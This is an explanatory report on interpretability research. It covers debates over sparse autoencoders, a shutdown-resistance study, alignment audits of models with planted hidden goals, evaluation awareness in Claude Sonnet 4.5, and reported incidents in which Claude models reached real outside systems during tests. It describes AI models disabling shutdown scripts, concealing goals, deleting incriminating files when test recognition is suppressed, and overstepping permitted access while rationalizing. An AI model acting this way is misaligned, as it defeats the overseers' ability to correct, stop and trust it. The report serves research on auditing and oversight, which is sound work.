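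They also cautioned that failure on one task may mean only that the task was a poor fit for the method. Similar results on other tests strengthened the case against sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods matched sparse autoencoders at probing, and even at finding errors in datasets. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers call their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. This support is only partly independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda were co-authors. Other groups reported poor results when they used sparse autoencoders to steer models or to make them forget information.

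Anthropic researchers, however, found a slight advantage for dictionaries in detecting biological misuse when they used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. The steering result is also disputed. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on Stanford's website about the field's methods, mentions a reply whose title claims that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

### Why readable features might lose

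Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a dictionary that listed exactly the concepts the model uses would need many entries to express it. Or the concepts may exist but be missing from the dictionary, so the probe has to approximate them with other features. The dictionary may also represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones, in which case limiting the number of features would not steer the probe toward the meaningful ones.

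Better training could help a sparse autoencoder learn a concept it had missed. It would not help if the concepts people care about don't reduce to a few features, and that failure would count against the whole approach. The team guessed that several of these problems occurred together but could not say how much each contributed.

Smith and colleagues also found a flaw in the common practice of grading a dictionary by the average interpretability of its features. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features, of which 9,900 are readable but each active on only one token in 10,000, while the other 100 are unreadable and each active on half of all tokens. By the average, 99% of the dictionary is readable. But a token activates, on average, about 50 unreadable features and one readable one, so a researcher looking at the features active on a token could make sense of only about 2% of them. Smith and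 colleagues recommend weighting each feature by how often it is active.

The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and turn to other subjects, such as models trained to deceive and models that reason in writing before they answer. They kept the method in their toolkit but argued that an investment of that size made much less sense if sparse autoencoders were one useful tool among several than if they were going to transform the field. Nanda's rule of thumb in the talk is that sparse autoencoders are good for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, while probes and steering vectors are better once a researcher knows which concept to look for.

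### From a distant goal to a two-week test

Nine months later the team turned this experience into a general procedure. Smith and colleagues described it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post in which the team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Its final goal is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to turn out well for humanity. Nobody can run an experiment on that, so the procedure breaks it down:

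1. Work out how a piece of research could help AGI go well.
2. Choose a "North Star", a stepping stone toward that goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are tested.
3. Choose a proxy task that tracks the North Star and gives measurable results today, such as suppressing this behavior in a current model.
4. Try the simplest methods first, including prompts, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning. Develop something new only if they fail.

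A proxy task is good only if success on it would make the researcher believe that the North Star was closer. Reconstruction error fails this test because nobody knew what level of error would make a dictionary useful. The post also warns against optimizing too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie.

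Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang followed roughly this procedure in a project that the team supervised. Their North Star was to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. For the proxy task, they put the cue in every training example and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. The technique could also prevent emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that OpenAI had traced to persona features.

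In the post's approach, projects can also begin with curiosity, but they have a time limit, which the team usually sets at two weeks. Researchers choose a setting where a discovery would probably matter and explore it freely, stopping every few days to ask what they have learned. When the time is up, they look for an objective test of their idea. If there isn't one, they drop the project or extend it once.

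Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin worked in this way when they compared a reasoning model with the ordinary model it came from. The two models mostly predicted the same next words. The large differences came at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the ordinary model was quite good at reconsidering too. This suggested that reasoning training mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. To test this, they had the ordinary model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

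The researchers thought of that test after they had the idea, which the post allows. Such a test is weaker evidence than one chosen in advance, because people can pick a test that their idea is likely to pass. The prediction about the hybrid model was still risky, since the model could easily have performed no better than the ordinary one.

### A model that disabled its own shutdown

The post's best example of starting simple concerns an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems. A model solving math problems learns that the computer will shut down when the model asks for the next problem. Some models found and disabled the shutdown script, some of them even after being told "please let us shut you down". An AI might do this because it wants to survive or because it thinks its job is to finish the problems.

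Google DeepMind's team investigated the behavior in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Applying feature dictionaries and circuits to such a large model would have taken a lot of resources, so they started by reading its written reasoning. According to Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the reasoning showed a misguided attempt to complete what Gemini treated as its main task. Its instructions to do the math and to allow shutdown conflicted, and it sometimes continued the math. The researchers tested this explanation by stating in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else, and Gemini then complied every time. They ended the investigation without examining the model's activations.

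Changing the prompt was an important part of the evidence because a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its behavior. If Gemini had been set on surviving, clarifying its priorities should not have made it comply every time. The experiment shows that conflicting instructions were enough to produce the behavior in this setting, but it doesn't rule out a weaker preference for survival that a direct order can override.

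The explanation also doesn't cover every model. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade describes increasingly firm prompts, the firmest of which told the model to allow shutdown and put this above "literally any other instruction". Firmer wording reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, which differed greatly in how often they resisted. Its title also attributes the resistance to unfinished work. Models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, even though developers normally put their most important rules there.

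Google DeepMind's team could not examine the internals of OpenAI's models, but it speculated that models trained heavily for coding might treat a shutdown script as another puzzle to solve. The guess is sensible, though testing it may take more than reading and prompting. The case shows that simple methods can settle a question that seems to need an elaborate one, but also that they may not always be enough.

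### Newton, Galileo and the ten-year limit

The procedure depends on the team's goal of producing useful results within about ten years. Its members think AGI could arrive in two to five years, and they especially value work that would be ready by then. They would keep this goal even if AGI were 20 years away, because they believe long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps and research goes faster with frequent feedback. To them, basic science without clear milestones feels like "fumbling in the dark".

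The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo raised the objection about Newton in the comments on the December post, and gave Darwin as a second example. He argued that it is hard to predict what a theory will be good for. He also argued that constantly asking about impact changes researchers, because people who feel short of time stop following the open-ended curiosity that leads to the deepest discoveries. He added that if a scientific approach to making AI safe succeeds, people will know in advance that it will work, whereas with an engineering approach they have to get lucky. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from modest improvements, and that these can greatly reduce the risk from AI.

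Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, argues for curiosity with a story about glass. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making lenses for spectacles. Within a decade, Galileo had ground Murano glass into a telescope and shown Venice's senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky and found evidence that the Earth was one planet among others. Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, thinks AI offers a similar chance to study thinking, because it is the first example of intelligence besides our own that researchers can take apart.

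A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity was hardly idle, since he had been working on major astronomical questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help. Bau agreed and revised the post. By the corrected account, Galileo would have met all of the team's requirements except naming a practical use. He had a new instrument, an important question and a place to look where almost anything he saw would be informative, and he was sketching the moon within months.

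Arguments from Newton and Galileo also suffer from selection bias, because people remember the curious professors who found something, not those who spent ten years on a question that led nowhere. Chris Potts gives examples from AI in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. For instance, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, later helped researchers design better networks of a different type. This supports the claim that understanding has unexpected uses, but those uses can be unwelcome. The use here was to make models more capable, and another commenter on the December post pointed out that curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers.

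In its appendix, the team concedes to critics that curiosity-driven science may well produce the largest breakthroughs, that some of the field should pursue it, and that the team's own members disagree about how much of it to do. The team differs from the critics on what an additional researcher should do, because it thinks too many already choose basic science for enjoyment. It also describes the two weeks as a checkpoint, after which a researcher can try another approach to the same hard problem.

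This answers the claim that the procedure forbids ambition, but its main assumption, that ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded, is weakly supported. The team admits in the appendix that it finds this hard to tell. If many people say they want to reverse-engineer networks but few do, the next researcher might be more useful there. The ten-year premise is easier to defend for a team whose purpose is to prepare for AGI. Physicists can leave a question to the next generation, but research on controlling a dangerous system has little value if it is finished after the system is built.

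### When the proxy stops tracking the goal

Critics also worry that a team will keep improving at a task after it stops representing what the team cares about. One commenter on the post gave the example of prefilling, in which a researcher writes the beginning of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. This works surprisingly well on current models, perhaps because they don't detect it, but a more capable model might. The commenter therefore preferred to build artificial test models with the abilities that future models are likely to have. The team prefers to explore real models, because a model built for an experiment can have quirks that will never appear elsewhere, but it accepts artificial models for testing a specific idea.

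*the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 essay, goes further and argues that measuring performance displaces efforts to understand models. Interpretability takes a lot of resources, and the team's procedure compares it with methods that take few and don't look inside the model. According to the essay, the work that continues is whatever performed best in this comparison, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

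The team can point out that a proxy task may itself measure understanding. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and other researchers who had not been told the goal tried to find it. Another such task is to predict how a small change to the prompt will affect a model, as in the shutdown case. Proxies and understanding therefore need not compete, but this doesn't fully answer the point about easy methods. If researchers develop a difficult tool only after the easy ones have failed, and the easy ones first fail on a dangerous model, the difficult tool won't be ready in time.

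### Leo Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse circuits, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI's team. He compares the pragmatic approach to looking for a bug by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information and may mislead. A debugger lets the programmer step through the program and inspect everything, which can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks full understanding of a model would do the same for questions that are hard to settle from behavior alone, such as whether the model is scheming.

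Gao's other reason is that AGI will probably be very different from today's models. A researcher who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice that a new kind of model will break it. Someone who fixes software by switching settings until it works, by comparison, has no idea when the fix will stop working. Gao says that many pragmatic methods are certain to break eventually and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

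He also denies that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can write down when a feature should be active, replace its actual activation strengths with the ones their explanation predicts, and measure how much worse the model performs. They can similarly test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behavior. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, so the field uses weaker ones and has plenty of room to improve. He hopes that if researchers fully understood a model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, they would learn how to build an understandable GPT-2.

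These measures are better than reconstruction error because a wrong explanation can fail them, but they don't show that an explanation is useful. Google DeepMind's team wants to judge ambitious projects, like everything else, by what they achieve on tasks, whereas Gao is willing to fund progress toward understanding before it has any use. The measures have also had problems, since Drori's nonsense task showed that pruning can produce a small, accurate circuit for a rule the model never learned.

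A commenter asked Gao what "full understanding" could mean. A large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If the goal is only to give more reliable answers than other methods, the commenter saw no reason to call it ambitious rather than pragmatic. Gao had already granted that full understanding might be impossible, and defended pursuing it as a bet that would bring enormous benefits if it succeeded. That is a reasonable argument for devoting part of a field's effort to it, and the Google DeepMind team agrees that ambitious work should be one bet among several.

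Another commenter gave a stronger reason to keep the bet. If developers find a warning signal inside a model and train the model to remove the signal, the model may learn to hide the problem. If they understood the cause, they could correct the problem itself. This argument identifies a specific situation in which partial understanding could fail, and researchers can test it on current models, which they cannot do with the appeal to Newton.

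### Lindsey's looser method

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, five people at the time, has been successful with fewer rules. According to the December post, they start with an interesting question and try everything, from features and probes to steering, until they understand what is going on. Lindsey uses objective tasks to confirm a finding at the end, but he finds them of little help during the research and is wary of focusing on them too much.

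Christina Lu's project on the character that a chatbot plays began with the question "What is the Assistant?" The researchers explored for a month or two without a definite goal before noticing that the main direction of variation in the model's activations corresponded to how much it was acting as an assistant. This discovery gave them their first measurable task, which was to keep activations high along that direction and test whether the model resisted jailbreaks better without losing ability. Google DeepMind's team believes the project might have made no progress if the researchers had insisted on such a task from the start.

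The same is true of the case that opens the post, in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its evaluation awareness. The post uses this as its main example of a well-chosen proxy task, but the work started because someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. The case is good evidence that a simple method can matter and that partial understanding can be enough, though it counts against choosing the task first.

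The team attributes Lindsey's success to his research taste and his early access to new models and private training data, where there is a lot to discover. It doubts that most readers have these advantages. But Google DeepMind's own researchers have much of the same access. They read transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training and found signs of evaluation awareness and odd outbursts such as "My trust in reality is fading". They report that this work was much less productive before they had a North Star, which suggests that access isn't the whole explanation. However, this is one team's impression of one project, and most of the evidence on how to organize curiosity-driven research is of the same kind. The strict time limit seems most useful for newcomers who have many possible projects and little sense of which are promising.

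### From Pasteur toward Edison

Until December 2025, the team studied models' internals in order to understand them. It then explicitly widened its subject to include work that either uses the internals or seeks understanding. A project can now steer a model without explaining it, or explain a model using only the text it writes. The first kind can fall in Edison's quadrant of Stokes's scheme. The shutdown study is harder to place because it explained only one model's behavior in one experiment, which is hardly fundamental understanding.

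In its companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* (2025), the Google DeepMind team replaces the hope of proving that a model is safe with the aim of "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". For example, if a model inserts a security hole into important code, researchers should be able to establish whether it was scheming or confused without explaining the rest of the model. The post also lists work that engineers would use in real products, which the team describes as a hedge in case its theories about AGI are wrong.

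The team's probes for monitoring Gemini, which it described in 2026, fit this last category. They follow directly from the comparison of March 2025, in which the best detector was a baseline that took little compute. In this work the team has moved toward Edison's purely applied research. The team was already interested in practical applications before it adopted the new philosophy. Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, a list of the team's posts, includes an advertisement from early 2025 for researchers in applied interpretability.

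Nanda denies that the whole team now does applied work, and its plans support him. They include basic research on what resembles goals and beliefs in a model, how reasoning models compute over thousands of words, and what training changes. These questions belong in Pasteur's cell. But according to the post, most discoveries about current models matter mainly because they show which methods work, since the models will soon be obsolete. If the team takes this seriously, it will care less about what a finding explains than Anthropic's circuit researchers did in 2025, and it will more often stop once it has answered the practical question, as it did in its Gemini shutdown study.

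Commercial pressure could also explain the change. In the December post, the team responds to this possibility by saying that it has a lot of autonomy and did not need to prove its usefulness to Google. The team's actions are stronger evidence against this explanation than its denial. It set a test that its favored method could fail, published the failure and cut back work on which it had spent most of a year. Google could benefit from probes that need little compute whatever the team's motive, but a team that mainly wanted to look useful had little reason to publicize how little it had learned from its previous project.

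## Auditing models before release and investigating incidents afterwards

An alignment audit is a search for hidden goals or unwanted tendencies in a model, usually before release. Interpretability researchers promise this use most often, because a model that behaves well only when watched could pass every behavioral test. Nobody can tell whether an audit of a real model has missed something, so researchers first tried the idea on a model in which they had planted a problem to find.

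### A planted goal

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Reward models make systematic mistakes, which a chatbot can exploit to earn higher scores. The researchers invented a list of such mistakes, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on synthetic documents describing the mistakes, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model also began to exploit mistakes it had only read about. It had apparently learned a general goal, to do whatever reward models score highly, and it concealed that goal when asked.

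Four teams who knew nothing about the goal or the training then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the goal, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to trick the model into revealing the goal, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it.

The result shows that an audit can work, but not how much interpretability contributed. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so either could explain why they succeeded and the fourth team did not. The data included the documents used to plant the idea, and a team that found them had most of the answer without examining any activations. A company can always search its own training data, so this is a fair method for an internal audit. It would help less with a goal that arose by accident,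 because no document would describe it.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Testing auditing tools on one model with one goal can't show which tools are worth having. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, with researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship program. They gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, one hidden behavior each from a set of 14. These included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. For each behavior, they trained some copies on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 synthetic documents that described it, a method borrowed from the hidden-goal experiment.

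Many of the copies revealed their planted behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They used two training methods, one of which made models less likely to reveal the behavior than the other did. They combined 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging disclosure to produce 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most trials it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

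| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a second model writing many prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a second model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
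| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work by repeatedly getting the model to write something other than a chatbot's answer, where its training to withhold information may not apply. None of them examines the model's internals. The techniques didn't help when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

The five tools that used activations did worse. On the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but they made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model. Steering toward honesty was harmful overall, although it had once exposed a lie by Claude 3 Sonnet that researchers already knew about.

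Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce the right evidence and still not help. The agent sometimes used it too little, couldn't separate the useful output from the noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a guess. A human expert might therefore get more out of a sparse autoencoder than Haiku 4.5 did, though that would be of little help to a company that wants to automate its audits.

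None of the benchmark's 13 sets of tools let the agent search the training data, so the benchmark does not test the method that may have mattered most in the 2025 hidden-goal experiment. The document-trained models were also the easiest to audit. Having the model continue raw text exposed the behavior in more than 80% of their audits, even for those with the stronger training against confession. The hidden goal in the 2025 experiment had also come largely from documents, so the teams who found it may have had an unusually easy target.

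### When the model recognizes the test

Anthropic audited the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. In the system card, the company says this was, to its knowledge, the first such audit of a frontier language model. The model had scored much better than its predecessors on tests of misbehavior. It also often remarked that it was being tested, and models rarely do anything harmful when they say this. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic and evaluators at two outside organizations had looked at this behavior.

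A company can exclude test results when the model writes that it is being tested. But the model might recognize a test without mentioning it, and the result would then show only how it behaves when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic used the model's activations to investigate that possibility.

The researchers began without a particular suspicion and trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a partly trained version of Sonnet 4.5. They then compared the features in an early version of the model with those in the final one. Several of the features that strengthened most on tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving were related to fake or fictional content. One responds to false statements and made-up terms, and another to text that looks machine-generated. OpenAI had used a similar comparison to find its toxic persona feature. In Sonnet 4.5, a feature for mystical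 and often harmful AI characters weakened, which suggests that part of the improvement was real.

A second method exaggerated the difference between two versions of the model. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The researchers calculated new scores:

amplified = final + α(final − earlier)

Suppose the final model gives the word "test" a score of 2 and the earlier model gives it 1. With α at 1, the amplified score is 3, so the word becomes more likely than in either model. The amplified Sonnet 4.5 called scenarios tests more often, sometimes where the normal model had not. The normal model's scores therefore reflected some recognition of the test in those cases, even though its output didn't mention it.

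### Steering against recognition

The researchers suppressed the model's recognition to find out whether it affected behavior. They chose 14 directions that might represent recognition. Ten were features from the autoencoder, including the ones that had strengthened during training. Each of the other four was the difference between the model's activations on two sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario." They steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token.

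The main test had 100 scenarios in which the model, acting as a company's AI system, could do something harmful to protect its own interests. In one, the model learns that a compliance scan is about to uncover its misconduct and that it can delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused. With one of the sentence-pair directions subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal answer hadn't mentioned a test, so it may have refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so.

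| Test | Sonnet 4.5 said it was a test | Harmful actions, normal | Harmful actions, recognition suppressed | Sonnet 4, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | |

As a control, the researchers steered with ten random features at the same strength. These reduced talk of testing less than the 14 deliberately chosen directions did, and they never led to a harmful action. Most of the 14 led to harmful actions at rates of 1 to 5% or not at all, and only the most effective reached 8 or 9%.

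Sonnet 4.5's recognition of the tests does not fully explain its 0% score, though the experiment is sometimes summed up that way. If it did, suppressing that recognition should have brought the model's rate of misbehavior close to its predecessor's. Instead, the rate rose only to a few percent on research sabotage, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4, and did not change on the financial tests. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more than the final version when the researchers steered it in the same way, so later training had improved something besides the model's ability to spot tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* also notes that the results don't suggest a secretly misaligned model.

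We also can't infer from the 8% figure how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in a real company. Steering may have left some recognition intact, which would make the figure too low, but it may also have damaged the model's judgment, which would make it too high. When the steered model deleted the incriminating files, it didn't reason about the deletion, which is unusual for a model that misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that steering might have put it into a state where it took every available action. The scenarios were also very similar to some used in training. The 8 or 9% represents eight or nine responses and is the highest of 14 results.

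The control is also limited because the random features matched the strength of the ten autoencoder features, but the researchers had scaled the four sentence-pair directions differently. A direction for "fictional" might also include something about ethics. Anthropic thought this unlikely, because neither the sentences nor the texts that activate the features concern good or bad behavior, but could not rule it out.

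According to the news site gentic.news, the UK's AI Security Institute later tried to repeat the method on GLM-5, a model with downloadable weights. The site reports that control directions about unrelated subjects, such as where to place things on a shelf, may shift rates of blackmail as much as directions about testing do. This doesn't overturn Anthropic's result, since a different model can respond differently and the ten random features used as controls had no such effect on Sonnet 4.5. But it gives more reason for caution, because ten controls are few if an arbitrary direction can sometimes have a large effect.

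Anthropic ran two further checks. In the first, an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behavior in longer conversations. Suppressing some of the directions again made the model behave worse, well beyond the effect of random features. For example, the model trained a system on user data clearly marked "Do Not Use". The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. The second check used 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model, without steering. The strength of the features predicted slightly better than chance which responses would be harmful. The features are therefore involved in the model's normal behavior, but explain only a small part of it.

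The audit gave Anthropic information that behavioral tests alone could not have provided. A score of zero could have meant that the model was safe or that it behaved well because it noticed the test. The steering results suggested that the second explanation accounted for only a small part of the score. Even that part need not be sinister, since Anthropic suspects that noticing a test merely reminds the model of its ethical principles.

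### Four incidents during cybersecurity tests

Other investigations began after models had done harm. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In September it added a fourth incident, from January. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and they could reach the internet. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the two organizations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

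Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. None of them had included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. In July, the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that it should not have relied on what Claude said it believed.

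The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, and most of the support for the new conclusion came from experiments on its behavior. The researchers showed separate copies of the model one piece of evidence each from the incident. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said the systems were real about 1% of the time. In other experiments, the researchers edited the transcript at a chosen point and let the model continue. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it admit this more often but hardly changed what it did. It abandoned its original plan only after an unmistakable statement that it was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to carry on.

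The researchers also asked the model whether its actions might do real harm. It admitted this 27% of the time when they described its answer as a private note that no operator would read, and 13% of the time otherwise. A reminder to stay within the assigned task stopped it 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way and had been reckless, and both conclusions would hold without any evidence from its activations.

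### What the activations added

The researchers still did not know whether the model internally represented the systems as real while writing that they were simulated. Reading its reasoning could not settle this, so they used two tools on its activations. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word in ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in a paragraph of English.

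The researchers used the template lens to look for words of doubt, such as "perhaps" and "probably", where the model was describing its surroundings as simulated. The lens detected these words at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences, although the model hadn't written any of them. The natural language autoencoder gave a somewhat more striking result. In 44 of the 234 cases where the model explicitly called its environment simulated, the autoencoder's description of the model's activations indicated that something was real.

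Both results fit the idea that the model had doubts it didn't express, but they also fit the less interesting possibility that its activations only reflected what it was reading. The systems were real, so the activations had to carry information about genuine websites and databases whether or not the model concluded that they were genuine. To interpret the 44 cases, one would want to know how often the tool indicates a real environment when a model is working in a simulation.

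The researchers faced the same difficulty when they looked for signs that the model was rationalizing, or inventing reasons to continue. They found a stable signal in 103 of 2,430 answers to their questions, about 4%. In one description, the model was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that this description might only summarize the text, since the model was writing an argument for why it could continue.

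A second model, an internal one that Anthropic never intended to release, provides a better comparison. When asked whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real, it often said no and then continued. The rationalization signal appeared in 10 of 210 such responses, and there was no reliable signal in responses where the model acknowledged the facts and stopped. Ten is a small number, but the contrast is informative because a tool that flagged rationalization everywhere would have flagged it in both groups. The same methods found no sign that this model was hiding doubts about whether its surroundings were real.

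Anthropic says the internal evidence on Mythos 5 is "inconclusive" on its own but weakly suggests a gap between what the model wrote and what it represented. The company says it put the most trust in the written reasoning and the answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience with them. That ranking is odd because the investigation had just shown how misleading the written reasoning was, though a familiar method with known faults can be safer than an unfamiliar one. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, and even about what it would mean for a model to hold a belief.

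The activations also contributed little to the search for a cause. The researchers used language models to scan training records for biased reasoning and found mild examples, which did not become more common during training. They then compared Mythos 5 with a version trained on a wider range of exercises in setting appropriate limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the median score for biased reasoning was 2 for that version and 4 for the released model. Anthropic still found no single root cause, but the comparison suggested that a wider range of these exercises could reduce biased reasoning.

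### Effects on releases

The audit findings for Sonnet 4.5 were mostly reassuring, and Anthropic released the model with the audit in its system card. The company recommended that such audits become a standard part of testing before release, and it has continued to do them. *Section 4b*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists further analyses of a model's internals.

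The Sonnet 4.5 findings affected what Anthropic was willing to claim. When it released the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic chose not to report full results from extreme scenarios involving blackmail, murder and false accusations, because the model showed many signs of recognizing them as tests. Anthropic expected that Haiku 4.5 was aware of being tested even when it didn't say so, and no longer trusted the scores. Withholding misleading scores is sensible, but it leaves outsiders with less to compare between models.

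Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included early exercises in respecting limits. The second version's training left them out and penalized asking the user unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it on the assumption that customers would agree. The company now thinks that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably made the model less aligned than later ones.

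The decision was easier to defend at the time than it is now. The difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between training runs, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Still, behavioral tests had given the company a faint warning, and the company gave more weight to its preference for a better product. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone examined the two versions' internals to find out whether the difference mattered. A comparison of features, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, could have addressed that question.

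The incidents had more effect than any audit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models while it added safeguards, and made simulated versions of the incidents a regular part of testing before release. One simulation gives the model an impossible task that tempts it to attack outside systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The two successors did so only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. This was a new form of the difficulty Anthropic had met with Sonnet 4.5. If a model can tell, or merely assumes, that it is in a test, the test can't easily show what it would do in a real situation.

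### What outsiders can repeat

AuditBench is the easiest of these projects to check because its models, training data and agent are public. Anyone with enough computing power can try a new tool on the same 56 models and compare the results. A tool's success on them is not direct evidence that it would work on Claude, since a model deliberately trained to flatter users may hide its flattery differently from one that picked up a bad habit by accident.

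Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the steering of Sonnet 4.5 without the model's weights, and some of the analysis also needs versions from partway through training. Outsiders can test the model's behavior and build realistic tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute did both. When it evaluated models as coding agents, a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.5 brought up testing unprompted less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could tell tests from real use when asked. The institute also built a simulated coding job that none of the models it tested could reliably distinguish from real records. This is a way to address test recognition without steering.

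Outsiders can also study evaluation awareness in open models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* used probes and steering on several of them and found that most models' outputs almost never identified a test as a test. It also found that recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the setting was. A company could use that result to write better tests for its own models, but the result doesn't confirm the figures for Sonnet 4.5.

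Anthropic published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so readers can check its account of what the model did and wrote, but not its claims about the model's activations. It also engaged METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incidents. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the first agreement ran for eight weeks and covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interviews with employees, who could share confidential information. In October 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers had received the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as Anthropic's own staff. If that access includes the tools for reading activations, METR could find out how often those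 tools indicate a real environment when a model is in a simulation.

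## Reading activations as words

One tool Anthropic used to look for hidden doubts in Mythos 5 describes an activation in a paragraph of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced it. In July, Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, which instead turns an activation into a ranked list of single words. Neither method requires researchers to label features by hand, so the main difficulty is checking whether the words are accurate.

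### From numbers to text and back

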